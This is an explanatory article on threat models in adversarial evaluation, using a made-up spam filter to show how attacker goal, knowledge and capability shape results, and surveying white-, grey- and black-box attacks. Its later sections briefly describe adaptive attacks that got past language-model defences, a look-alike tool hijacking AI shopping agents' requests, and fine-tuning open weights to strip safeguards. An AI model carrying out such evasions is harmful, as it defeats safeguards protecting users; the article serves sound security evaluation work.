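# Threat models graded by attacker knowledge in adversarial evaluation

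## The three parts of a threat model: goal, knowledge and capability

In an adversarial evaluation, the tester plays the attacker and tries to make a defence fail. Engineers test spam filters, malware detectors, fingerprint readers, image classifiers and chatbot safeguards this way. The result holds only for the kind of attacker the tester played, so every evaluation rests on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants (its goal), what it knows about the system and its defence (its knowledge), and what it can do or alter (its capability). Testers often want results for several attackers. They can keep the goal and capability fixed and let the attacker know more in each test, from nothing about the defence up to everything. Alternatively, they can list the parts of the system that someone might steal or take over, such as keys and datasets, and test every combination.

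### Secure against whom

People usually test a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, by counting its errors on randomly drawn examples. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Attackers do not choose inputs at random, and one who searches for the failure may do far better. An adversarial evaluation therefore searches for the worst input, and calling a system secure means claiming that no such search would succeed, whoever ran it.

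A claim that a classifier withstands attack needs limits on the attacker. An attacker who can rewrite the classifier's stored weights will always win, so without limits the claim is false of every system. If the designer never states the limits, nobody can refute the claim, because the designer can answer each successful attack by saying that the claim did not cover that sort of attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

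*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks that got past seven of the nine defences it examined from one machine-learning conference, gives an example of a proper claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the model and can change no pixel by more than 0.031 (on a scale from 0 to 1). With a claim this specific, an attacker knows what to aim for and which limits to stay within. Suppose a designer claims resistance to image changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, and a critic succeeds with changes that are larger, or small only by some other measure. Carlini and colleagues say the critic may have learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defence.

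### One spam filter, three changes

A simple spam filter might have a list of words, each with a weight. For each message, it adds up the weights of the listed words that occur, adds a constant, and delivers the message if the total is below zero. In symbols, the score is g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. In a made-up example, the constant is −1 and the list has four words: "winner" (+4), "prize" (+2), "attached" (−0.5) and "meeting" (−3). A message with "winner" and "prize" scores 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, so the filter blocks it.

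A spammer wants that message delivered. The spammer knows the four words and which of them count for or against a message, but not how heavily. The spammer can make two edits, each of which either disguises a bad word by misspelling it or adds a good word. Only two of the six possible pairs of edits bring the score below zero. Disguising both bad words gives −1, and disguising "winner" and adding "meeting" gives −2. A spammer who picks a pair at random therefore succeeds one time in three. The table changes one part of this threat model at a time.

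| Part changed | The attacker now | Choices of edits that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | wants this message through, does not know the weights, makes two edits | 2 of 6 |
| Knowledge | knows the weights | picks a winning pair every time |
| Capability | makes three edits | 4 of 4 |
| Goal | is content if any message gets through, and also sends one whose only listed word is "prize" | 3 of 3 for that message |

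The filter is the same in every row, but a tester who reported only that it stops two spam messages in three would be describing just one row.

A change of goal can also change what the tester has to count. The standard categories are integrity, where the attacker wants bad inputs accepted; availability, where the attacker wants to make the system useless to its honest users; and privacy, where the attacker wants to get confidential information out of it. For a spam filter, the tester counts delivered spam when the goal is integrity and lost legitimate mail when the goal is availability, and a filter could do well on one count and badly on the other. The table's last row distinguishes a spammer who wants any content through from one who wants a particular message through. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note this distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example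 Research*, though they treat it as part of what the attacker may do.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, give a workable rule for separating knowledge from capability. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows or can see, and capability covers what the attacker can alter. Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. For instance, authors disagree about whether permission to query the system and read its answers counts as knowledge or capability.

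The limits on an attacker's capability depend on the system. For images, testers usually cap the size of the change. For malware, where such a cap makes little sense, they require that the altered program still do its damage. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture crudely or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate the poor quality. A test that allowed only invisible changes would miss this attack. Computing power is also part of capability, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns against limiting it artificially, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

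### The same exercise on real systems

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), first published in a journal in April 2014, gave the scheme of goal, knowledge and capability its present form. One of its examples is a full-size spam filter of the kind described above. The attacker's goal was to get as much spam delivered as possible. The attacker knew the filter's word list, weights and threshold. The attacker could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam message, but could not touch the filter's training mail.

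With that much knowledge, the best attack is easy to find. The attacker goes through the word list from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, disguising each bad word that is present and adding each good word that is absent, until the permitted edits run out. Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters combined two learning methods with four lengths of word list, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, they performed about equally well. Under attack, they weakened at very different rates, and all of the spam got through after 30 to 50 edits, depending on the filter. A logistic regression with the longest word list held up best at every number of edits, but testing without an attack would have given the designer no reason to pick it.

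A second example in the same paper comes close to changing capability alone. A door-entry system checks a face and a fingerprint and combines the two scores. The attacker wants to pass as a particular authorised user, knows who that user is and which traits the system checks, and can forge exactly one of them perfectly. At a setting where the system would normally accept 0.1% of impostors, it accepted 10% of those with a forged face and about 70% of those with a forged fingerprint. Many people had assumed that an intruder would need to fake both. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming a perfect forgery is harsh, so these figures are better read as a warning than as a prediction of how often real attacks would succeed.

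### From zero to perfect knowledge

Research on such attacks predates the scheme. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get spam past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. In 2006 another group sorted attacks by whether they tampered with the training data or only with the inputs to the finished system. Researchers still described the attacker's knowledge loosely, in whatever way suited their application. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker has it. *Wild Patterns* uses four components: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses, such as which words occur), the learning algorithm, and the parameters learned in training, such as the word weights.

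Biggio and Roli then gave names to particular attackers. Where an attacker lacks a component, it works with a substitute.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Parameters | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | exact | exact | exact | exact | white-box |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | substitute | exact | exact | estimate | grey-box |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | substitute | exact | substitute | estimate | grey-box |
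| Zero knowledge | substitute | estimate | substitute | estimate | black-box |

Substitute data and models make attacks possible without inside information. A spammer with limited knowledge can collect ordinary mail and spam, perhaps label it by observing how the real filter classifies it, and train a substitute filter whose weights the spammer can inspect. The spammer then works out the best edits against the substitute and tries them on the real filter, where in practice they often work too.

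The "zero" in "zero-knowledge" is an exaggeration, as Biggio and Roli point out. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it sorts mail, and so has a fair idea of its training data. The attacker also needs some idea of the features, or the changes will have no effect. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that judges programs by what they do when they run. Carlini and colleagues use "zero-knowledge" differently, to describe an attacker who does not know that the defence exists, however much that attacker knows about the underlying model.

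White-box means full knowledge of the model's internals, black-box means no knowledge beyond what the model's outputs reveal, and grey-box covers everything in between. If each of the four components is either known or unknown, there are sixteen possible attackers, and the fourteen who know some components but not all are grey-box. These include a spammer who has stolen the training mail and a spammer who has read the source code, and a filter might stop either one but not the other. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a defence "withstood a grey-box attack" unless it specifies which components the attacker knew.

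Even the label "black-box" covers more than one case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for large language models, distinguishes an attacker who sees the model's numerical scores for each possible output from one who sees only the final text. Instead of using colour labels, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness the system uses when it runs (the actual values, or only their distribution), and whether the attacker may send queries and what comes back. Such a list is much harder to misread than a colour label. The three-part scheme has lasted better than the colours. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), organises its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by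 the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

Most evaluations report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal. The spammer who guessed at edits had a rate of one in three. The rate depends on what counts as a success, which matters most when the defence behaves randomly. One defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* switches off parts of a neural network at random each time it runs. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. When an attack counted as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy was just under 10%. The defence fails by either measure, but the choice of measure could change the verdict when results are closer.

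When testers try several attacks, the sound practice is to take the best attack for each input and then average over the inputs. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs. Reported separately, each has a success rate of 50%, but a real attacker would use whichever one works on each input and succeed every time.

The rate also depends on whether the attacker designed the attack for this defence. An attack is adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the tester has to build a new one.

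*Wild Patterns* gives a cautionary example from 2013, when two researchers built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could think to. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a version with a nonlinear decision rule. The researchers supposed that the nonlinearity protected it, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. A later attack followed the gradient of the detector's own scoring function, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and got past nonlinear classifiers without much trouble. The same two researchers later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

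Researchers can know that attacks should be adaptive and still design weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace fitting the attack to the defence by hand. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found that designers of language-model defences tested adaptively even less, mostly running fixed collections of old attacks. They attacked twelve such defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero. Knowledge of the defence does not explain the whole gap, since the new attackers also had a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, hundreds of human volunteers.

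The idea that the attacker knows the defence is much older than machine learning. Security researchers usually credit it to Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 treatise on military ciphers. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, though it is debatable how far this settles which attacker to test.

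## How a graded family is built by adding knowledge

A graded family is a sequence of threat models that differ only in what the attacker knows. To build one, a tester fixes a goal G and a capability C and chooses sets of knowledge K₀ ⊂ K₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Kₙ. Each set contains everything in the previous set plus at least one more item. Level i is the threat model (G, Kᵢ, C). Because G and C stay the same, the tester can attribute any difference in results between two levels to knowledge. If the attacker at level 3 could also make more edits than the attacker at level 2, the tester couldn't tell whether the added knowledge or the extra edits caused the difference.

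### Five levels for one spam filter

The made-up filter with the words "winner", "prize", "attached" and "meeting" is too easy to beat for this purpose. A spammer who disguises both bad words always gets through, whatever their weights, because only the filter's negative constant remains in the score. (Picking two edits at random works one time in three, but it ignores what the spammer knows.) The example therefore needs a third bad word, "claim", with a weight of +1, and a message that contains all three. The message's score is 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 6.

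The filter delivers only messages that score below zero, and the spammer can still make two edits to get this one delivered. Each edit either disguises one of the three bad words or adds one of the two good ones, so there are five possible edits and ten possible pairs. Only one pair works. Disguising "winner" lowers the score by 4 and adding "meeting" lowers it by 3, which brings it to −1. The next best pair, disguising "winner" and "prize", brings the score only to 0.

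| Level | What the spammer learns at this level | Best use of it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing; the spammer is unaware of the filter | send the message unchanged | 0 |
| 1 | a filter is blocking the message | try any pair of edits | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | the design: the filter adds up weights, which are 4, 2 and 1 for the bad words and −3 and −0.5 for the good ones, in an unknown order | disguise one bad word and add one good word | 1 in 6 |
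| 3 | mail similar to the filter's training mail | disguise "winner" and add either good word | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | the exact weight of each word | disguise "winner" and add "meeting" | always |

At level 1, the spammer has a reason to edit the message but doesn't know how. Knowing the design helps narrow the options. Two disguises lower the score by at most 6 and two additions by at most 3.5, so the spammer can work out that the successful pair has one of each, which leaves six possible pairs. The similar mail at level 3 provides evidence about the weights. In this example, the spammer has collected plenty of spam but little ordinary mail, so "winner" is clearly the worst of the bad words, while "meeting" and "attached" look equally good. With the exact weights, the spammer can compare those two words directly.

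All five spammers know what spam is and how people write emails. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) calls an attacker's knowledge of the task itself domain knowledge, and advises testers to assume that the attacker usually has as much of it as the designer. The table leaves out any hints this knowledge might give about the best edits. An unaware spammer could misspell "winner" by accident, so at level 0 the tester has to count only the attacks that someone would make with no filter in mind.

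### Monotonicity and its conditions

V(K) denotes the best success rate that any attack can reach with knowledge K and capability C. This rate must be an average over all the filters that the provider might have installed, and an attack must be a rule that turns whatever the attacker learns into a choice of edits. Otherwise, a spammer who happened to guess the winning pair for one particular filter would succeed every time, and V would be 100% however little the spammer knew.

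There are six ways to assign the three weights to the bad words and two ways to assign the two weights to the good words, so twelve filters fit the design in the table. A spammer who knows only the design, and always disguises "winner" and adds "meeting", succeeds against two of the twelve. A spammer who also learns which bad word is heaviest succeeds against six, and one who learns every weight succeeds against all twelve.

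Suppose K and K′ are two states of knowledge with K ⊆ K′. An attacker who has K′ can ignore the extra knowledge and carry out the best attack from K, with the same success rate, V(K). The best attack from K′ is at least as good, so V(K) ≤ V(K′). This property is called monotonicity. It holds on average over everything the attacker might discover, so a single discovery can still lower the success rate the attacker expects, as when a spammer finds out that the filter is stricter than most.

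The argument assumes that the attacker's capability stays the same. If the spammer has to use one of its two edits to find out the weights, it learns which pair of edits would succeed but can make only one of them, and its success rate drops to zero. The argument also assumes that the attacker can ignore knowledge it doesn't need without any loss. An attacker with a deadline might do better without a million stolen emails if it had to sort through them before starting.

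The remaining condition is that the defender does not react to the attacker's new knowledge. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, retell a card-game example that shows why this matters. Two players guess the colour of a hidden card, and the second player hears the first one's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither player knows the colour, the second player's best choice is the opposite colour to the first player's, and each can expect $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and get $2. Each player therefore gets $1 less when both know the colour, but would do even worse by ignoring that information while the other used it.

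Something similar can happen when only one side learns more. In a game from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can pay for a chance to find out the opponent's move. If the information becomes too cheap, the opponent retreats to a safe move that leaves the first player worse off. The first player would then gain from being able to promise not to look. Likewise, a mail provider who learns that spammers have the weights might hold back all mail from strangers, which hurts the spammers as well as everyone else. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) shows that in almost any game, some small change that gives a player more information will hurt that player, unless one restricts in advance how the game may change.

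Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, even if the opponent reacts. Real defence is not zero-sum because defenders also care about honest users, and a defender who discovers that the weights were stolen can change them, which makes the stolen copy out of date. In an evaluation, the tester usually freezes the defence before the attack begins, so the defender cannot react and the results apply to a fixed defence.

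Monotonicity lets a tester apply results from one level to another. If no attack from K₃ succeeds more than 5% of the time, then no attack from K₀, K₁ or K₂ does either, so security at one level implies security at every lower level. Conversely, an attack that works at one level works at least as well at every higher level. The second inference is easier to support by experiment, because a successful attack proves that V is at least as high as the rate it reached, while after a failed attack there may still be a better one that the tester did not find. A successful attack at the top level does not show how secure the lower levels are. The example filter always fails at level 4, but it stops five out of six messages from a spammer who knows only its design.

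### When one state of knowledge contains another

The definition of a graded family relies on one set of knowledge containing another, and a plain list of the items in each set is a poor guide to whether it does. A spammer who has the filter's weights may not have a list of the messages it would block, but can work out whether it would block any given message. For the purposes of an attack, the weights therefore contain that list.

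*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) builds a theory around this idea for attacks on image classifiers. It represents each thing an attacker may know as an information extraction oracle, an imaginary machine that takes a query and returns an answer. The oracle for a model's parameters returns all of them, whatever the query. The oracle for its scores takes an image and returns the model's score for each class, and it can also count the attacker's remaining queries.

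One oracle dominates another if a polynomial-time program, which may use randomness, can turn each of the stronger oracle's answers into the answer the weaker one would have given. An exact item dominates a list of candidates that contains it among decoys, and a shorter list dominates a longer one that includes all its entries. One bundle dominates another if, for each item in the weaker bundle, some single item in the stronger bundle dominates it.

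A label is the class that a model finally chooses, such as "blocked". Anyone who sees the scores can work out the label by finding the highest score, but the scores can't be worked out from the labels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that agree everywhere except on one image, where their scores differ but their labels do not. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same answers from both models and cannot tell which scores are right. Similarly, doubling all the weights and the constant of the spam filter doubles every score without changing any decision.

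Knowing the parameters likewise dominates knowing the scores and the architecture (the layout of the network). An attacker with the parameters can run the model to get any score and can see the layout directly. No program can always recover the parameters from scores and the architecture, because for most networks infinitely many settings of the parameters fit any finite number of scores. Model-stealing attacks can come close, however.

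Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede that a linear model is different, because enough answers let the attacker solve for the parameters exactly. The spam filter is linear, so a spammer who knows its five words and can see scores needs six queries to find the constant and all five weights. A blank message scores −1, which is the constant. A message with only "winner" scores 3, so that word's weight is 4, and four more messages give the other weights. For this filter, unrestricted access to scores amounts to knowing the exact weights. Two levels of attacker knowledge that are distinct for a neural network may therefore be equivalent for a simpler system.

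### Four diagrams of attacker knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort attacker knowledge into four categories: model, data, training and defence. They draw a Hasse diagram for each category, with lines running upward from weaker oracles to stronger ones. Two oracles with no upward path between them are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other.

The diagram orders what an attacker can know about the model, with labels and a list of possible architectures near the bottom. Scores are above labels, and the exact architecture is above the list. Combinations are higher, and the parameters are above everything else. The diagram branches in the middle because some attackers can't be ranked against each other. For example, one attacker may see scores but have only a list of possible architectures, while another knows the exact architecture but sees only labels. Each knows something the other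 doesn't.

The data diagram has three basic items: the training data, other data from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere. None dominates another. Even the training data does not dominate a fresh sample from the same distribution, because no program can turn one collection of images into another specific collection. Only combining them creates an order, so an attacker with two kinds of data ranks above an attacker with just one of those two.

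The training diagram has the defender's exact training procedure at the top. Below it are sets of procedures that share some property the attacker has learned, such as the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Each extra property narrows the set and moves the attacker up. An attacker who knows only the loss function is on a different branch from one who knows only the optimiser (the method for adjusting the parameters).

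Only the defence diagram is a single chain. At the top, the attacker knows the defence and its parameters. In the middle, the attacker knows the defence but has only candidates for its parameters, and at the bottom, the attacker has only a list of possible defences. Adding an unaware attacker below these makes a graded family of four levels. Testers who vary only the attacker's knowledge of the defence can follow this order, although none of the 83 attack papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any such knowledge.

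### Blackwell's ordering

Statisticians had a similar order long before. In the early 1950s David Blackwell asked when one experiment is more informative than another. An experiment in his sense is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Write Pᵢ(x) for the probability that the source P produces signal x when the true state is i. Another source Q is a garbling of P if there is a fixed table of probabilities R(x, y) such that, for every state i and signal y,

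Qᵢ(y) = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) R(x, y).

Someone who receives a signal x from P can produce a signal y with probability R(x, y), without knowing the true state, and y will have the same distribution as a signal from Q. Suppose P reveals which of "meeting" and "attached" has the greater weight, and Q names the right word three times in four. A spammer with P can imitate Q by switching to the other word a quarter of the time. A spammer who already knows to disguise "winner" succeeds 100% of the time with P and 75% of the time with Q.

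Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, is that Q is a garbling of P if and only if every decision maker can do at least as well with P as with Q, whatever the decision. The forward direction repeats the argument for monotonicity. In the monitoring example from *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), the holder of a rich log can deliberately degrade it and follow any policy designed for a poorer log, but the holder of a poor log cannot always do the reverse. The converse, which is harder to prove and more informative, is that if Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is the better source for some decision.

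Security researchers have adopted the theorem by replacing decision makers with attackers. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), a system leaks through a channel, and the attacker has initial beliefs about a secret and a gain function that scores each guess. One channel is at least as safe as another if no attacker does better with it, whatever the attacker's beliefs and gain function. This holds exactly when processing the output of the leakier channel can reproduce the safer one. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of distinctions, with the stronger observer able to tell apart everything the weaker one can.

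Blackwell's order differs from Fenaux and Kerschbaum's mainly in assuming that decision makers have unlimited computing power. In a public-key cipher such as RSA, the public key mathematically determines the private key, so Blackwell's order treats someone with only the public key as being as well informed as someone with both. The cipher is useful because no known method can compute the private key from the public key in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A definition that requires efficient computation is therefore better for real attackers.

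Both orders are also stricter than a tester needs to compare two attackers on one system. With the goal fixed and the population of filters known, V(K) is a number, so the tester can rank any two states of knowledge by it. But the tester would first have to find the best attack from each state, and the ranking might not hold for the next system, whereas domination gives an order before anyone has run an attack.

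### Knowledge that cannot be ranked

Whether the filter's training mail or its weights are more useful to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose one spammer has stolen the mail but does not know how the provider trained on it, and another has stolen the weights but has never seen the mail. The weights are better for getting spam delivered, because they reveal the winning pair exactly, while the mail allows only an estimate. The mail is better for finding out whether a particular private letter was used in training, because the attacker can search for it. An attacker with only the five weights can do little more than guess.

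The two goals rank the two thefts in opposite orders, so by Blackwell's theorem neither source can be a garbling of the other, as *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that, in general, if a source separates some states better than another source does and others worse, some decision will depend on telling apart exactly the states it confuses.

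The example depends on the first thief not knowing how the provider trained the filter. With the training mail, the learning algorithm, all its settings and any random numbers it used, that thief could rerun the training, obtain the exact weights and so have everything the other thief has. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's rule for bundles does not cover this case, because it requires a single item that dominates the weights, and here the attacker must combine several. A tester who uses their diagrams should check separately what an attacker could compute from items in different categories.

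Published attacks can be incomparable in the same way. Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply their scheme to five attackers from an earlier study of projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps toward misclassification while limiting the total change. One attacker has the model's parameters but not the training data or procedure. Another has the training data and the original procedure, but only the model's scores and architecture. Both know the defence fully. Each attacker knows something the other does not, although the labels white-box and black-box suggest that the one with the parameters knows strictly more.

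A graded family must avoid such pairs, since each level has to contain the one before. The tester therefore has to choose which knowledge to add first. The spammer who knows the filter's design could next acquire a large collection of spam, which reveals the heaviest bad word, or a large collection of ordinary mail, which reveals the heavier good word. The spam raises the success rate from one in six to one in two. The ordinary mail raises it to only one in three, because the spammer must still pick among three bad words. With both, the spammer always succeeds. Either order gives a proper graded family with the same first and last levels, but the filter looks weaker at the middle level if the spam is added first.

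The spam collection gives the higher success rate, but that does not make it the higher level, because the order reverses when both spammers receive the same collection of spam. The spammer who already had it still succeeds one time in two, while the one who had ordinary mail now always succeeds. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) proves that, for a given goal, if one source is at least as good as another whatever the attacker believed beforehand, it remains so when both attackers receive the same further source. That condition fails here because the spam collection is better only for a spammer who does not already know the heaviest bad word.

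The four attackers that Biggio and Roli named also form a graded family, with knowledge added in one order. Their zero-knowledge attacker first learns the features, then the learning algorithm, and finally the training data and parameters together. Adding the last two together avoids having to order them. The sequence omits an attacker who has stolen the training data but does not know the algorithm.

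### Degrees of possession of one secret

Some researchers use "graded" for a different kind of model, in which an attacker can partly possess a single secret. Researchers usually analyse cryptographic protocols with the Dolev–Yao model, whose attacker can read, block, replay and forge any message on the network but cannot decrypt anything without the key. This attacker either knows a given message or key or does not. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) replaces this binary distinction with a degree of knowledge between 0 and 1.

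The degree to which an attacker has a derived item depends on the degrees of the items used to derive it. An attacker who has an encrypted message to degree 1 and its key to degree 0.7 has the contents to degree 0.7, the smaller of the two. Secrecy fails when the degree for a secret reaches a chosen threshold. If every degree is 0 or 1, these rules give the same deductions as the ordinary model.

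Moran wants to capture leaks that are harmless one at a time, such as small differences in how long a computer takes to use a key. After each leak, the model multiplies the old degree by a number between 0 and 1 for the new evidence. Since this can never raise a degree, the rule makes most sense for candidate keys. Suppose a wrong candidate starts at 1, each leak multiplies its degree by 0.6, and the attacker discards candidates below 0.5. The candidate's degree is 0.6 after the first leak and 0.36 after the second, when the attacker discards it. Moran gives the example of leaks that reduce 2¹²⁸ possible keys to about 2⁵⁰, few enough that an attacker might try them all. Moran also describes leaks as raising the degree for a secret until it reaches the threshold, which the multiplication rule cannot do, so the model seems to use one number for two different things.

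The Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol passed the ordinary analysis but could fail once leakage was included. This result concerns one attacker who learns more about a secret during a run. In a graded family, by contrast, each level is a separate attacker with whole items of knowledge that the previous one lacked. Moran makes a similar distinction between the fuzzy model and older work that varies what kinds of secret an attacker may compromise. Attackers who have observed one leak, two leaks, three leaks and so on do form a graded family, but a narrow one, since each level adds only more evidence about the same key.

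## Where knowledge ends and capability begins

A graded family of threat models works only if the attacker's capability stays the same from level to level, so the tester needs a rule for telling capability from knowledge. With the spam filter, most cases are easy to classify, such as knowing the weights (knowledge) and editing a message (capability). Permission to send test messages, a copy of the filter to practise on, or a stolen password would be harder to classify.

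### Two rules for drawing the line

Grosse and colleagues treat observing as knowledge and altering as capability. This rule usually works, but their table of attacks puts observing the model's outputs under capabilities, next to changing inputs and labels. This is understandable, because an attacker usually has to act, by submitting an input, to see an output.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in its study of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf with signed authorisations called mandates. An attacker in its model has access capabilities, which cover whatever the attacker can read, write, invoke or control, and knowledge of the deployment, such as which language model the agents use. The attacker needs access to carry out a threat. Knowledge alone is not enough, but it makes the attack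 simpler or more likely to succeed.

The two rules give different results for an eavesdropper, who listens to messages between agents without changing them. Eavesdropping is only observing, so it counts as knowledge under Grosse and colleagues' rule, but Aviv and colleagues list it as access. They list the contents of a mandate as both access and knowledge, once as claims the attacker can get at and once as something it knows.

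One of their own demonstrations is hard to reconcile with their rule. A camera store and its competitor sell through a payments platform where everyone's agents share one set of tools. The competitor registers a price-quoting tool with nearly the same name as the official one, so some shopping agents send their requests to it. It returns correct quotes, but the requests reveal the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor then presents one of these identifiers to the service that issues payment credentials. The service checks which channel a call arrives on but not the caller's role, so it issues the credentials. This second step achieves nothing without a live identifier, so the attack depends on a piece of information.

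Whether knowledge is necessary or merely helpful is a matter of degree. A spammer who doesn't know the weights still succeeds one time in ten by guessing, while someone who guesses at a 128-bit key succeeds one time in 2¹²⁸. Both lack a piece of information and differ only in their odds of success. Aviv and colleagues score how easily an attacker could exploit a threat by the access required, the number of earlier compromises and any special timing or role, but not by knowledge. Their scores therefore can't separate threat models that differ only in what the attacker knows.

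Classifying an item by what the attacker could do with it is more useful here. An item is knowledge if it only helps the attacker choose better among actions that were already available, and a capability if it lets the attacker take a new action or take an old one more often. The filter's weights are knowledge, because a spammer who learns them still makes two edits. For the eavesdropper, a live tap is a capability and a recording from last month is knowledge. This distinction matters in the payments attack because last month's identifiers would belong to finished transactions.

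### Queries, copies and computing power

By this test, permission to query the filter is a capability, and the answers are knowledge. Sending a query is an action the defender can count, limit or notice. To measure how much the answers alone help the attacker, a tester can provide a fixed list of messages with the filter's decisions and allow no queries.

The query budget, or the number of queries allowed, is also a capability and has to be the same at every level. Only one of the ten possible pairs of edits gets the message with three bad words past the filter. Suppose the spammer can test some pairs before sending the message, and each test shows only whether the filter would deliver the edited message. The table gives the success rates for the aware spammers.

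| Level | No tests | 1 test | 5 tests | 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: knows there is a filter | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 | always |
| 2: knows the design | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | always | always |
| 3: has similar mail | 1 in 2 | always | always | always |
| 4: knows the weights | always | always | always | always |

Suppose a spammer at level 1 succeeds one time in ten with no tests. The leaked design alone raises the success rate to one in six, five tests alone raise it to three in five, and the two together make success certain. A tester who allows no tests at level 1 and five at level 2, thinking that a better-informed spammer would naturally have them, would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the leaked design.

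Even when every attacker has the same budget, its size affects the gap between knowledge levels. The gap between levels 1 and 3 is 40 percentage points with no tests, 80 with one test and zero with nine. A very large budget therefore makes secrecy look worthless, and Grosse and colleagues found that published black-box attacks tend to assume impractically large budgets.

Whether a private copy of the filter counts as knowledge or capability depends on whether the spammer can look inside it. A spammer who knows the weights can build a copy, so level 4 already includes one. If the tester forbids practising on it, the filter will look safer at level 4 than it is. A sealed copy, which the spammer can run but not open, is a capability because it allows unlimited tests that nobody else can see. If a tester limits everyone to one test on the real filter but gives the level 2 spammer a sealed copy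 as extra knowledge, that spammer can get around the limit by testing on the copy.

Computing power is a capability too, although an attacker can use it to turn one piece of knowledge into another. The tester should set the same computing limit for every knowledge level, high enough for the most demanding attack. If the limit rises with the level, the tester may attribute to knowledge an improvement that came from the extra computing power. If the limit is too low, an attacker with a large network's weights may be unable to search them properly and may do no better than one who guesses. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the weights needn't be secret.

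### Keys and weights

A stolen key is information, but it counts as a capability if it lets the attacker sign, command or change something. If it only unlocks a file for reading, it counts as knowledge, because the tester could hand over the file's contents instead. Aviv and colleagues classify control of a user's signing key as access, because whoever controls it can produce mandates in the user's name.

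Suppose a mail provider's administrator password lets its holder rewrite the filter's weights. If a tester adds the password at level 3 as one more secret the spammer has learned, the success rate jumps to 100%. The provider may respond by hiding its training mail, but it needs to change the password and limit what any one password can do.

Reading a model's weights is knowledge, and changing the weights in the running system is a capability. Changing a private copy is harder to classify because it depends on the attacker's goal. A spammer who alters a stolen copy of a spam filter doesn't get any mail past the real one, so the copy is useful only for what it reveals. But an attacker who wants dangerous help from a language model can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and then use that copy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adopts a threat model of this kind, malicious fine-tuning,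 for gpt-oss, a safety-trained OpenAI model with openly available weights.

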